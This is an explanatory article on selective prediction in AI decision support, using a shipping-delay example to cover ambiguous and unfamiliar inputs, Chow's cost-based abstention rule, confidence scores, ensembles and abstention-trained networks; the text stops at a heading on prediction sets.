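# Selective prediction and abstention in AI decision support when inputs are ambiguous

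## What does it mean for a decision-support system to abstain?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction or a recommendation to act on. Most such systems answer every case they receive. Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that can abstain on some cases, which means withholding an answer for now. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

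A distributor that imports spare parts by sea uses a system to predict whether each inbound container will arrive late, and a planner must decide whether to send replacement stock by air. Air freight and running out of stock are both expensive. Suppose the carrier reports a ship on time, but port data show a queue for the berths that would delay it by four days. A system that cannot abstain must still pick "late" or "on time", which is a forced decision. A system that can abstain could leave the prediction blank, ask the carrier when it last updated its estimate, check again the next day, or send the case to someone who knows the port. If it does make a prediction and is wrong, that is a wrong commitment.

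### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

An input is ambiguous when it fits two or more answers that call for different actions. If the warehouse holds six weeks of stock, nobody will book air freight whether or not the ship is late, so conflicting reports about the ship don't make the input ambiguous.

Ambiguity has several sources, and any of them can affect the container. One is overlapping outcomes, where containers with the same route, carrier and season arrive on time in some weeks and late in others. *WAY* (2025), a study that predicts ships' destinations and arrival times from the positions they broadcast, reduced the average error in arrival time from 4.26 days to about three. It attributes the weak arrival estimates to waiting time caused by port congestion and shipping due dates, which makes arrival times inconsistent from voyage to voyage.

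Inputs can also be ambiguous because the sources conflict, as the carrier and the port do here. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) gives the medical example of a doctor who holds back a diagnosis because the test results contradict each other. Conflicting sources don't necessarily deserve equal weight. *Beyond the Next Port* (2026), a paper on forecasting voyages, cites a Hong Kong case in which a model that combined port-call records with ship tracks cut the mean arrival error by 54.53% compared with the times the vessels reported. This is a second-hand result from one port, and we can learn little from an average over all ships about the days when the sources disagree. Still, it gives the planner a reason not to treat the carrier's word as the default.

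An input can also lack details. Suppose everyone agrees that the ship will dock on the 14th, but the order record has no required delivery date. Whether the 14th is late depends on a date that only the customer knows. In *Position*, a paper about chatbots, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) call this underspecification, meaning that the user hasn't supplied all the information or hasn't said exactly what the task is.

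An input can be unfamiliar without being ambiguous. Here the container comes from a port that the distributor has never used, and nothing in the training data (the past records from which the model learned) resembles it, but the evidence may be clear to anyone who knows that port. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls abstaining on ambiguous inputs ambiguity rejection and abstaining on unfamiliar ones novelty rejection. Novelty can come from a gap in the training set, a broken sensor, or drift, when the world changes after training. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

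The two need separate checks because ambiguity rejection withholds answers on cases near the boundary between answers, and a container unlike any in the records can sit far from that boundary. The system may then give a confident answer for no good reason. The survey's category of ambiguity rejection is also somewhat broader than ambiguous inputs, because it includes cases where the model is too simple for the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Abstaining is sensible there too, but those cases would be clear with a better model.

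### Which uncertainty more evidence can reduce

The textbook account divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not yet learned. More data will remove only the epistemic kind. In their standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) warn that neither notion is absolute, because changing what one measures can turn one kind into the other.

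Suppose 40% of containers on a route arrive late in a given season. Ten thousand more records of route and season would make that estimate more precise but leave the planner just as unsure about any particular container. Adding the length of the berth queue to every record may reduce that uncertainty by splitting the containers into a group that is nearly always late and a group that almost never is. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, a useful extra feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average but can raise it for a single case. In its example, a sale looks almost impossible until one learns that the location is a Park Avenue penthouse, which moves the odds closer to even and makes the outcome harder to predict. Extra features also tend to raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model has more to learn from the same number of records.

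Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small constructed example to prove the stronger claim that uncertainty can be entirely epistemic by the field's standard measure, and so supposedly reducible, yet no amount of the usual data reduces it. The example is easy to adapt to the docks. All the distributor's records come from old terminals, but this container is going to a new one, where delay depends entirely on whether the terminal works nights. That fact has no bearing on delays at the old terminals, so a million more of the old records would leave the uncertainty at one full bit, the same as for a fair coin toss, while one phone call would remove it.

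Young therefore distinguishes uncertainty that no evidence can reduce, uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and uncertainty that only data from another source can reduce. If a small share of the records does come from the new terminal, the uncertainty eventually falls, but the number of records needed is inversely proportional to that share. If the share is one in a thousand, the distributor needs hundreds of records before the uncertainty changes much. The proof concerns an artificial case and doesn't show how much real uncertainty behaves this way. It does establish that whether more evidence would help depends on which evidence is added.

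Asking a question is one way to change the evidence. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in an underspecified request looks irreducible until the system can ask about it. In the experiments they review, estimates of reducible and irreducible uncertainty rose and fell almost together across a wide range of methods, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 (1 would mean an identical ordering of cases). A system therefore can't use these estimates alone to decide whether to wait or ask, and its designer has to know what further evidence exists and when it arrives.

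### Four forms of abstention and what they cost in time

Abstention doesn't stop the clock. The container keeps moving, and the last flight that could bring the replacement stock leaves on Wednesday regardless.

The easiest form of abstention to build is withholding, where the system shows no prediction and the planner has to spend time judging the case from scratch. The system can also ask someone who has the missing detail, such as a customer who knows the delivery date. A reply takes a few minutes if the customer picks up the phone and perhaps a day if the carrier's office is closed for the night. Asking is pointless when nobody has the answer.

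Waiting postpones the decision so that more evidence can arrive. It suits overlapping outcomes because it can supply evidence that past data cannot, such as tomorrow's ship position. The delay itself often matters less than the options lost in the meantime. In *When to Commit and When to Defer*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study decisions in which information improves while options expire. In their stock-replenishment example, orders are reviewed on Monday and Thursday. The cheaper supplier stops taking orders before the forecast is updated, leaving only a more expensive, more flexible supplier. The buyer therefore pays the higher price for anything ordered after the update. The distributor's planner may face the same problem if a truck from a sister warehouse has to leave on Monday and only air freight is available by Wednesday.

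Handover passes the case to a person to decide. This takes up that person's working time and adds any time the case spends in a queue. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) also lists a more powerful model as another place to send a withheld case. The planner still gets a machine's answer that way, so this option is closer to a slower way of deciding than to abstention.

A system can combine these forms. For example, it can ask the carrier, wait until noon for a reply, and hand the case over if none comes. Some work leaves no time for this. Ruggieri and Pugnana name medical emergencies, collision detection and aircraft autopilots as settings where abstaining would do harm, and they recommend that the system give its prediction there and state how uncertain it is. Even when there is time, there is usually a deadline, so the system needs a fallback, which is the action that follows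 if the case is still undecided at the deadline. If the planner has done nothing by Wednesday, the fallback is "no flight", whether or not anybody chose it.

Researchers use "deferral" for two of these forms. Liu and colleagues use it to mean waiting, but in research on learning to defer, which Ruggieri and Pugnana survey, it means handing the case to a human expert. A "deferral rate" of 20% could therefore mean that the system postponed a fifth of the orders or that it sent a fifth of them to an expert, which are very different operations to run.

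### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Formally, a selective predictor is a pair $(f, g)$. The prediction model $f$ produces an answer for the input $x$, and the selection rule $g$ accepts it (1) or withholds it (0):

$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

In practice $g$ usually compares a confidence score, a number that ranks cases by how likely the answer is to be right, with a bar that the designer sets. Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases:

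$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\, g(X)]}{\phi(g)}$$

Here $Y$ is what actually happens and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. The loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so selective risk is an error rate. For a system that forecasts the day of arrival, $\ell$ could instead be the number of days between the forecast and the actual arrival.

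Suppose ten containers are due this week, and the model would get seven right if it had to decide on all ten. The table shows what happens as the confidence threshold rises under two different confidence scores, A and B. The model's answers are the same throughout.

| Bar | Containers decided | Coverage | Wrong (score A) | Selective risk (A) | Wrong (score B) | Selective risk (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
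| None | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30% |
| Medium | 8 | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| High | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 3 | 60% |

With score A, the system decides fewer containers and gets fewer of them wrong, as intended. But at the high bar it withholds its answer on five containers, and two of those answers would have been right. These two are false abstentions, and the planner has spent time on them unnecessarily.

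With score B, the same policy increases selective risk. Raising the threshold lowers selective risk only if the cases it removes are wrong more often than the accepted cases were on average, and score B removes the good answers first. This could easily happen if the system drew its confidence from the carriers' own reports and the carriers slowest to admit a delay reported most firmly. A more ordinary example is forecasting, where the width of the prediction interval (the range of arrival dates that the system considers plausible) often serves as a confidence score. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) caution in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* that wide intervals don't necessarily go with large errors, and that narrow ones can occur in conditions that the model systematically misses.

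Rabanser and Papernot use a system's accuracy when it must decide every case to compute the best result any ranking could achieve. If a system is right on seven containers in ten, a perfect ranking would let it avoid errors up to 70% coverage. At 80% coverage, at least one in eight of its decisions would be wrong, which is the error rate with score A. Real systems mostly fall short of this limit, partly because their scores misrank cases and partly because the inputs are ambiguous. If two containers look identical in the inputs but only one will be late, no score computed from those inputs can predict which one.

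Calibration is often confused with good ranking, but they are separate properties. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the containers it calls with 70% confidence turn out as predicted. If the system gave each of the ten containers 70% confidence and was right about seven, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, because any threshold would accept all of them or none. A correction that rescales the scores without changing their order also leaves the same containers accepted at any given coverage. When Rabanser and Papernot tested the most common correction on image recognition, it improved calibration but left the distance to the ceiling largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the cases, reduced that distance the most.

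Calibration still matters when a planner has to weigh the chance of a delay against the price of a flight, because the planner needs outcomes given a 70% probability to occur about 70% of the time. Ranking is enough for picking the five safest containers of the week.

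## When does abstaining cost less than deciding?

Abstaining is better than deciding when it does less harm than the mistakes it prevents. In a 1957 paper, Chow made this an exact rule for machines that read cheques and other business documents. A misread digit could go unnoticed, whereas a rejected one only had to be rescanned or sent to a person. Chow worked out more of the rule's consequences in a 1970 paper. Both papers are in the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977).

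### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs $d$, a number between 0 and 1. For an input $x$, write $P(k \mid x)$ for the probability that $k$ is the right answer. A system that answers $k$ will be wrong with probability $1 - P(k \mid x)$, which is therefore also the expected cost of that answer. The cheapest answer is the most probable one, and its expected cost is

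$$r(x) = 1 - \max_k P(k \mid x)$$

Abstaining costs $d$ whatever the right answer turns out to be. The system should therefore abstain when $r(x) > d$, or equivalently when

$$\max_k P(k \mid x) < 1 - d$$

The total cost is the sum over individual cases, so choosing the lower-cost option for each input minimizes the total. If abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure. With two possible outcomes, this rule becomes a band of probabilities within which the system abstains (Hellman and Raviv, 1970, *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*). In this example, the system would abstain when the probability of delay is between 20% and 80%. If $d$, the cost of abstaining relative to an error, is above one half, the band disappears, because the more likely of two answers has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

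The abstention penalty $d$ also determines how many correct answers the system gives up for each error it avoids. At $d = 0.1$, the most certain cases it withholds are 90% likely to be right, so among these it gives up nine correct answers for each error avoided. In a 1970 paper, Chow proved the general result that the slope at any point on the curve of error rate against rejection rate is $-d$. The first abstentions avoid the most errors per case withheld, but they also give up correct answers. With two outcomes, the best answer is never more than 50% likely to be wrong, so on average the system withholds at least one correct answer for each error it avoids.

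Hellman and Raviv also give a limit on the workload. The system's answer to every withheld case would have had a probability of at least $d$ of being wrong, so the share of cases withheld can't exceed the forced error rate (the error rate when the system must answer every case) divided by $d$. For example, a system with a forced error rate of 10% will withhold at most 40% of cases at $d = 0.25$.

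The quantity to compare with $d$ is the probability that the best answer is wrong. Entropy, a common measure of how spread out the probabilities are, can rank cases differently, and *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) notes that it is not the optimal score when all errors cost the same. If a ship is equally likely to dock on Monday or Tuesday, the entropy is 1 bit and the best guess is wrong half the time. If Monday has a 55% chance and Tuesday and Wednesday have 22.5% each, the entropy rises to 1.44 bits, but the best guess is wrong only 45% of the time.

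Chow's rule gives the lowest cost only if someone knows what errors and abstentions cost, the probabilities are correct, and the cost of abstaining is fixed. The fixed cost is the least realistic of these assumptions at the docks, because a review costs more an hour before the last flight than on Monday, and more when there is a backlog. Correct probabilities are also hard to get. *Removable Defects* (2026), a paper on the economics of deliberate deficiency, cites a 2016 proof by Cortes and colleagues that, for predictors restricted to a limited family of models, the best cases to withhold are not simply those with low confidence, and a separate function has to pick them.

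### Two errors with different costs

Chow's 1957 paper already allowed some errors to count more than others, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. For the parts distributor, suppose needless air freight costs $2,000, a missed delay costs $10,000 and a review costs $500. Suppose also, for now, that the reviewer is always right. These figures include only what the distributor pays beyond what it would have paid had it known the arrival date, so air freight that turns out to be needed counts as zero.

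If $p$ is the probability of delay, the expected costs are as follows.

| Action | Expected cost | $p$ = 3% | $p$ = 1/6 | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flight | $10,000 × p | $300 | $1,667 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Flight | $2,000 × (1 − p) | $1,940 | $1,667 | $1,000 | $200 |
| Review | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $500 |

Doing nothing is cheaper than a review when $10{,}000p < 500$, or when $p$ is below 5%. Booking the flight is cheaper than a review when $2{,}000(1-p) < 500$, or when $p$ is above 75%. The planner should send cases in between to the reviewer.

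Without a reviewer there is a single threshold, where the two remaining actions cost the same:

$$10{,}000\,p = 2{,}000\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The planner should book the flight whenever the chance of delay is above one in six. At exactly one in six, booking and not booking each have an expected cost of about $1,667, and at every other probability the better choice costs less. A review that costs more than $1,667 is therefore never worth buying. In general, if a missed delay costs $M$, a needless flight $N$ and a review $c$, a review costs less than deciding when the chance of delay is between $c/M$ and $1 - c/N$. This range exists only if $c < MN/(M+N)$.

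Reviewing the container at 17% saves the most, $1,167. At 50%, a review saves only $500 because the flight is more likely to be needed anyway. A system that sends people the cases closest to 50% would therefore use up its reviews on the wrong containers.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares ways of combining several probability estimates, shows that a wrong probability adds cost only where it leads to a different action, which happens when the estimate and the true probability fall on opposite sides of a threshold. If the true chance of delay is 30% and the model gives 60%, the container goes to review either way. If the true chance is 4% and the model gives 6%, the distributor spends $500 on a review to avoid an expected loss of $400. The mistake is much more expensive if the true chance is 30% and the model gives 3%, because nobody books a flight or reviews the case,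 and the expected loss is $3,000 where a review would have cost $500.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

An infallible reviewer must have evidence that the system lacks, for instance from a call to the terminal. A reviewer who has only the same conflicting reports and reads them no better than the model does is just as likely to be wrong, so the $500 is wasted.

Suppose the reviewer does have better evidence but is still wrong in a share $e$ of cases, equally often for late and punctual containers. A review then costs $500 plus the expected cost of those mistakes:

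$$500 + e\,[\,10{,}000\,p + 2{,}000\,(1-p)\,]$$

Comparing this with the other two actions gives a narrower band.

| Reviewer wrong in | Review pays between |
|---|---|
| 0% of cases | 5% and 75% |
| 5% | 6.3% and 58.3% |
| 10% | 7.6% and 46.4% |
| 20% | 10.7% and 30.6% |
| 35% | nowhere |

The band narrows mostly at the top, where containers are probably late and a fallible reviewer will sometimes cancel a flight that the distributor needed, at a cost of $10,000 each time. If a reviewer misses one delay in ten but never raises a false alarm, the band ends at 50%. If the reviewer catches every delay but books a needless flight for one punctual container in ten, it ends at about 72%. The distributor therefore needs to know how often its reviewers miss delays, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

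### Setting a limit instead of a price

Some organisations can't measure the harm from an error and the burden of abstaining in the same unit. The distributor, for example, might have to weigh a customer's lost goodwill against a planner's working hours. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) mentions this problem and analyses two alternatives to a direct comparison, both of which it credits to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. An organisation can fix the coverage it requires and look for the lowest selective risk, or fix the selective risk it will permit and look for the highest coverage.

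Required coverage suits a firm with a fixed number of reviewers. If they can handle 20 containers out of every 100, the system has to decide the other 80. Inácio and colleagues set their acceptance threshold this way, accepting roughly the required share of forecasts and rejecting those with the largest predicted errors. A permitted risk suits a firm that has promised customers that no more than, say, 5% of automatic decisions will be wrong.

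An example with 100 containers in four groups shows how the formulations are related, treating both kinds of error as equally bad. In each row, the last two columns show the results when the system decides that group and all the safer ones above it.

| Containers | Chance that the best answer is wrong | Expected errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 50% | 2% |
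| 20 | 10% | 2 | 70% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 25% | 5 | 90% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 40% | 4 | 100% | 12% |

With a required coverage of 80%, the system decides the first two groups and half of the third, and its selective risk is 6.9%. With a permitted risk of 5%, it decides the first two groups and can decide an average of 2.5 containers from the third. Both limits lead to a cutoff at a 25% chance of error, the same cutoff Chow's rule gives for $d = 0.25$.

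More generally, Franc and colleagues prove that when the true probabilities are known, an optimal strategy for any of the three formulations can take the same form. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, accepts it if that loss is below a threshold and withholds it if the loss is above. Cases exactly at the threshold may need a lottery, as in the third group here, where the system cannot tell the containers apart but the limit leaves room for only some of them. The result covers any loss function, including the unequal dollar costs above. A designer can therefore build one ranking of cases and let management choose the threshold.

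A limit on risk or coverage therefore still implies a cost of abstaining. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) had already derived the explicit relation between a permitted risk and this cost. The two can differ widely. In the example, a system permitted 5% errors accepts cases with a 10% chance of being wrong, and some with a 25% chance, because the very safe containers bring down the average. A manager who set that limit might wrongly suppose that the system abstains on any case with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

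The formulations also behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a storm moves 20 containers from the safest group to the riskiest, and the distributor adjusts its threshold to stay within its limit.

- At a required coverage of 80%, the reviewers still get 20 containers, but the selective risk more than doubles, from 6.9% to 14.5%.
- At a permitted risk of 5%, the errors stay within the limit, but the number of reviews rises from about 28 to 52.
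- At a fixed price of $d = 0.2$, the number of reviews rises from 30 to 50.

Under the risk limit, the cutoff falls from a 25% chance of error to 10%. The system now acts as if a review cost less than half as much as before, even though the reviewers are busiest that month. A firm that chooses a risk limit should therefore check what it implies in a bad month as well as an average one.

### If nobody knows the costs

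A manager could fairly object that figures such as $10,000 for a missed delay are invented. Air freight rates change daily, and the damage from a late part depends on whether a customer's machine is idle. A band from 5% to 75% may therefore look more precise than the figures behind it justify.

But a planner who must decide every case and leaves the costs out of the calculation is still making an assumption about them. Booking a flight only when a delay is more likely than not treats the two errors as equally expensive. At the distributor's figures, a planner following that rule would not fly a container with a 40% chance of delay, and would face an expected loss of $4,000 to save the $1,200 cost of flying. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) makes a similar point about approving production processes. Its cost-based threshold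 has the same form as the one-in-six rule, and it treats the industry's customary cutoffs and safety margins as implicit approximations to such thresholds.

A firm can also work backwards from its current policy to the costs that would justify it. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the inequalities that costs must satisfy for a given policy of deciding and rejecting to be optimal. Suppose the distributor books no flight for a group of containers that are late 2% of the time, reviews a group late 30% of the time, and flies stock for a group late 80% of the time. With flights at $2,000 and reviews at $500, leaving the first group alone makes sense only if a missed delay costs at most $25,000, and reviewing the second makes sense only if a missed delay costs at least $1,667. If the sales department believes that a missed delay costs $40,000, either its estimate or the policy is wrong. People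 who can't name a cost can often say whether it falls within such a range.

A rough estimate of the cost of a missed delay may be enough when the system can abstain. If that cost is between $5,000 and $20,000, the lower edge of the review band lies between 2.5% and 10%, and the upper edge stays at 75%. The uncertainty matters only for containers whose probability of delay is between 2.5% and 10%. Without a reviewer, the single threshold could be anywhere from 9% to 29%, so the same uncertainty affects a much wider range of probabilities.

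Changing costs are a reason to keep the threshold adjustable. *Removable Defects* calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and says a system is badly built if nobody can update its threshold when costs change. If air freight doubles to $4,000, the upper edge of the band should move from 75% to 87.5% that day. The model needs no retraining because its probabilities haven't changed.

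The manager's objection still has some force when the system uses the wrong cost for abstaining. Suppose a review costs $1,500 once the planner's interrupted work is included, but the system still uses $500. Review is worth its cost only between 15% and 25%, yet the system orders it for everything from 5% to 75%. A container at 50% then costs $1,500 to review, when booking the flight would have had an expected cost of $1,000. For containers the system sends to review outside the 15% to 25% range, the distributor would do better with no option to abstain. It should therefore measure what a review costs before setting the band.

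## How does a system recognise an ambiguous input?

A system cannot test for ambiguity directly, so which ambiguous inputs it detects depends on what its confidence score measures. A designer can compute a score from a single prediction, compare the predictions of several models, or train a model to produce its own score.

### Scores from a single prediction

The cheapest scores need only the probabilities that a model already gives. They are the highest class probability, which Chow's rule uses, the entropy, and the margin, which is the gap between the best answer and the runner-up. (Language models can also put a confidence into words, which raises problems of its own.)

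For a container that is either late or on time, all three scores rank cases in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability of delay is from 50%. The rankings can differ when there are more than two possible answers, such as when the planner needs to know the day of arrival.

| Container | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
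| A | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 5 points | 1.23 bits |
| B | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% | 45% | 17.5 points | 1.54 bits |

A is the more doubtful container by margin because Tuesday is a close second. B is more doubtful by the other two scores, and it is also the one to withhold first under Chow's rule if all wrong days are equally bad.

In practice the choice among the three may hardly matter. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, tried them all on a text classifier with three possible answers, withholding the least certain 10% of cases each time. The average F1 on the remaining cases was between 0.862 and 0.863 for every score. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its claims about that class that are right.)

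All three scores can be high on an unfamiliar input, such as the container from a port that the distributor has never used. They also don't distinguish conflicting evidence from ignorance. A 50% chance of delay may mean that the carrier and the port have sent firm but contradictory reports, or that neither has sent anything. Only methods that record ignorance as a separate quantity can separate these two cases.

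A score can also measure uncertainty about something the user doesn't need to know. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. Their model first predicts 4,096 yes-or-no features of the molecule, then uses them to rank candidate molecules from a database. Uncertainty about the features was a poor guide to whether the top candidate was correct, and uncertainty about the ranking was a much better one. Similarly, a shipping model could give high uncertainty for the hour a ship will dock but very low uncertainty for whether it will meet its deadline, which is all the planner needs to know.

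### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task separately, for example from different random starting points. Averaging their predictions gives a new probability, and the spread between them gives a new score. Jürgens and colleagues use a standard formula that splits the entropy of the average into two parts. With $S$ models and predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(S)}$,

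$$H\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{r} p^{(r)}\right) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{r} H\left(p^{(r)}\right) + \text{disagreement}$$

Suppose every model in the ensemble gives container C a 50% chance of delay. For container D, half the models say 90% and half say 10%. The average is 50% for both containers, so the total entropy of each is one bit. For C, each model's own entropy is one bit and disagreement is zero. For D, each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement.

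A system that abstained only when its models disagreed would still decide C, which is as ambiguous as an input can be. Disagreement indicates that the training data have not settled the question. It misses overlapping outcomes, where the models have correctly learned that the outcomes are about equally likely. A designer looking for ambiguous inputs should therefore use total uncertainty, or the highest probability after averaging the models' predictions. The molecule study's results fit this. Total uncertainty over the candidates was the strongest score overall, and the standard estimates of the epistemic part alone brought no improvement.

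*probly* (2026), a software library with its own benchmark, adds to the evidence for ensembles from Rabanser and Papernot's result with five averaged networks. It compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The methods that beat the baseline used different mathematical representations of uncertainty, which suggests that the choice of representation matters less than how the ensemble is built. Evidential methods, which train one network to estimate the uncertainty in its own probabilities, did consistently worse than the baseline.

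The drawback is that five networks take five times as much computing to train and run as one. Another method trains only one network and repeats its prediction with random parts switched off, but Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) note in *SelectiveNet* that this can take hundreds of runs per case. Rabanser instead compares copies of one network saved at different stages of its training, so the designer has to train only once.

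Adding more models doesn't help if they all lack the same information. If no record in the training data includes the length of the berth queue, five networks can all give the same confident but wrong prediction. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Jürgens and colleagues also tested scores that measure how far a case is from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Such a score might flag the container from the new port, but it would not flag one on the distributor's busiest route, even if the chance of delay were 50%.

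### Networks trained to abstain

In 2019, two groups tried to build abstention into training itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv argued that a network which will answer only 80% of cases shouldn't spend its capacity on the other 20%, much as a student who may choose five exam questions out of ten might study only five topics. Their network, SelectiveNet, has one output for the prediction $f$ and another for the selection score $g$, which runs from 0 to 1. Training minimises

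$$\hat r(f,g) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; c - \hat\phi(g)\right)^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the selective risk on the training data, $\hat\phi$ is the coverage there, and $c$ is the designer's target coverage. The second term adds a penalty only when coverage is below $c$. Without it, the network could reduce its risk by accepting only a few very easy cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\lambda$ to 32, so with a target of 80%, a network that accepts 70% of cases incurs a penalty of $32 \times 0.1^2 = 0.32$, and one that accepts 79% incurs a penalty of 0.0032.

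The network also has a third output, used only during training, which makes a prediction for every case and gets half the weight in the overall objective. Without this output, the network might narrow to 80% of the cases before it had learned any useful features, and then learn nothing from the rest.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat each prediction as a bet. The network divides one unit of money among the $m$ possible answers and a reserve. Money on the right answer pays back $o$ times the stake, money on a wrong answer is gone, and the reserve comes back unchanged. If the network puts $b_j$ on the right answer and keeps $b_0$ in reserve, it finishes with $b_j o + b_0$. Training maximises the average of

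$$\log\left(b_j\, o + b_0\right)$$

Because the logarithm penalises large losses heavily, the network does better to keep a reserve when the answer is doubtful. The payoff $o$ has to lie between 1 and $m$, because above $m$ the network should always bet everything and below 1 it should never bet. If the network is predicting whether a container will be late or on time, and $o = 1.5$, it should keep all its money in reserve unless one answer has a probability above $1/1.5$, or 67%. At 85%, it should bet 55% of its money and keep 45%. The network therefore starts betting at the same probability at which Chow's rule would start answering if abstaining were penalised a third as much as an error.

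The designer can set a threshold on the reserve after training, so one network can be used at any coverage level, whereas SelectiveNet must be retrained for each target. But as the example also shows, the ideal reserve can be calculated from the probabilities, so it contains no new information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the benefit comes from the network learning better internal features.

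### Simple scores against trained ones

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for an ordinary network that used its highest class probability as its score. SelectiveNet differed in both its network and its score, so this comparison does not show which difference lowered the error rate.

In *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two with a test that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2022. They keep the trained network but rank the cases by its highest class probability instead of its selection score. The table gives the error rates at 50% coverage on three image collections.

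| Images | SelectiveNet, own score | SelectiveNet, highest probability | Deep Gamblers, own score | Deep Gamblers, highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 10.4% | 4.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-100 (larger photographs) | 5.5% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 15.5% | 15.4% | 21.8% | 14.4% |

The simple score did best in every row, although SelectiveNet's own score was practically equal on the cars and slightly better on ImageNet-100 at 70% coverage. The special training did improve the networks slightly. When they had to answer every CIFAR-100 input, both had an error rate of about 21.7%, against 22.3% for an ordinary network.

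Mishra and colleagues attribute the weak selection scores to the training data. A large network gets nearly every training example right by the end of training, so it has few mistakes from which to learn which cases are hard. They add a term to SelectiveNet's objective that pulls the selection score towards the highest class probability. Using its own selection score, the resulting network had an error rate of 3.3% on ImageNet-100 at 50% coverage, the lowest in that row of the table. On the car images, it performed about as well as the simple score. These are the developers' own results on images and may not carry over to shipping records.

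*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compared a language model trained to abstain with the same model before that training, set to abstain when its confidence score fell below a threshold. When this baseline used a strong confidence measure, the trained model's apparent advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones largely disappeared, and its remaining lead came mostly from better answers.

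A distributor building its first abstaining system should start with the highest class probability as its confidence score, averaging it over a few models if resources allow. It should use a trained score only if that score performs better than this baseline on the distributor's own records.

### Teaching a model the label "not enough evidence"

SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers must learn which cases are doubtful from ordinary labels. Another approach is to label the doubtful cases. Chandrasekaran's model, EvaluatorDPT, chooses among YES, NO and TBD ("to be decided"), and many of its roughly 419,000 training examples are labelled TBD. The examples come mainly from public collections of sentence pairs in which the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For instance, "The manager approved one new project" leaves open whether she approved all the new projects.

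A model could learn to recognise inputs with a missing detail from labelled examples. For instance, planners could label past orders "TBD" when they can't be decided without a delivery date, and the model could learn the pattern. A TBD output can then indicate that the file lacks something, whereas a low probability indicates only that the model is unsure.

On 44,597 test cases, the model chose the right label 82.6% of the time. It wrongly answered YES or NO in 2,872 (20%) of the 14,064 cases that belonged under TBD. It was fairly confident in these errors, giving an average probability of 74% for the false YES answers and 67% for the false NO answers. It also wrongly abstained on about 9% of the clear cases by labelling them TBD.

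Chandrasekaran compares the three-way model, which can answer YES, NO or TBD, with a version that must answer YES or NO. Average F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.49 in the forced version. This is a weak test because TBD is the correct answer in almost a third of the cases, and the forced version can't get any of them right. A more useful comparison would be with a model trained only on YES and NO, with a threshold on its confidence. The study applies its thresholds to the three-way model instead, so the results don't show that learning TBD is better than adding a threshold to an ordinary classifier.

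The design also makes decisions easier to account for later. For each case, the system can log the three probabilities, the model version and the thresholds in force, so a reviewer can reconstruct why the case went to a person. A decision can still be wrong even when the log shows how the system reached it.

### Prediction sets

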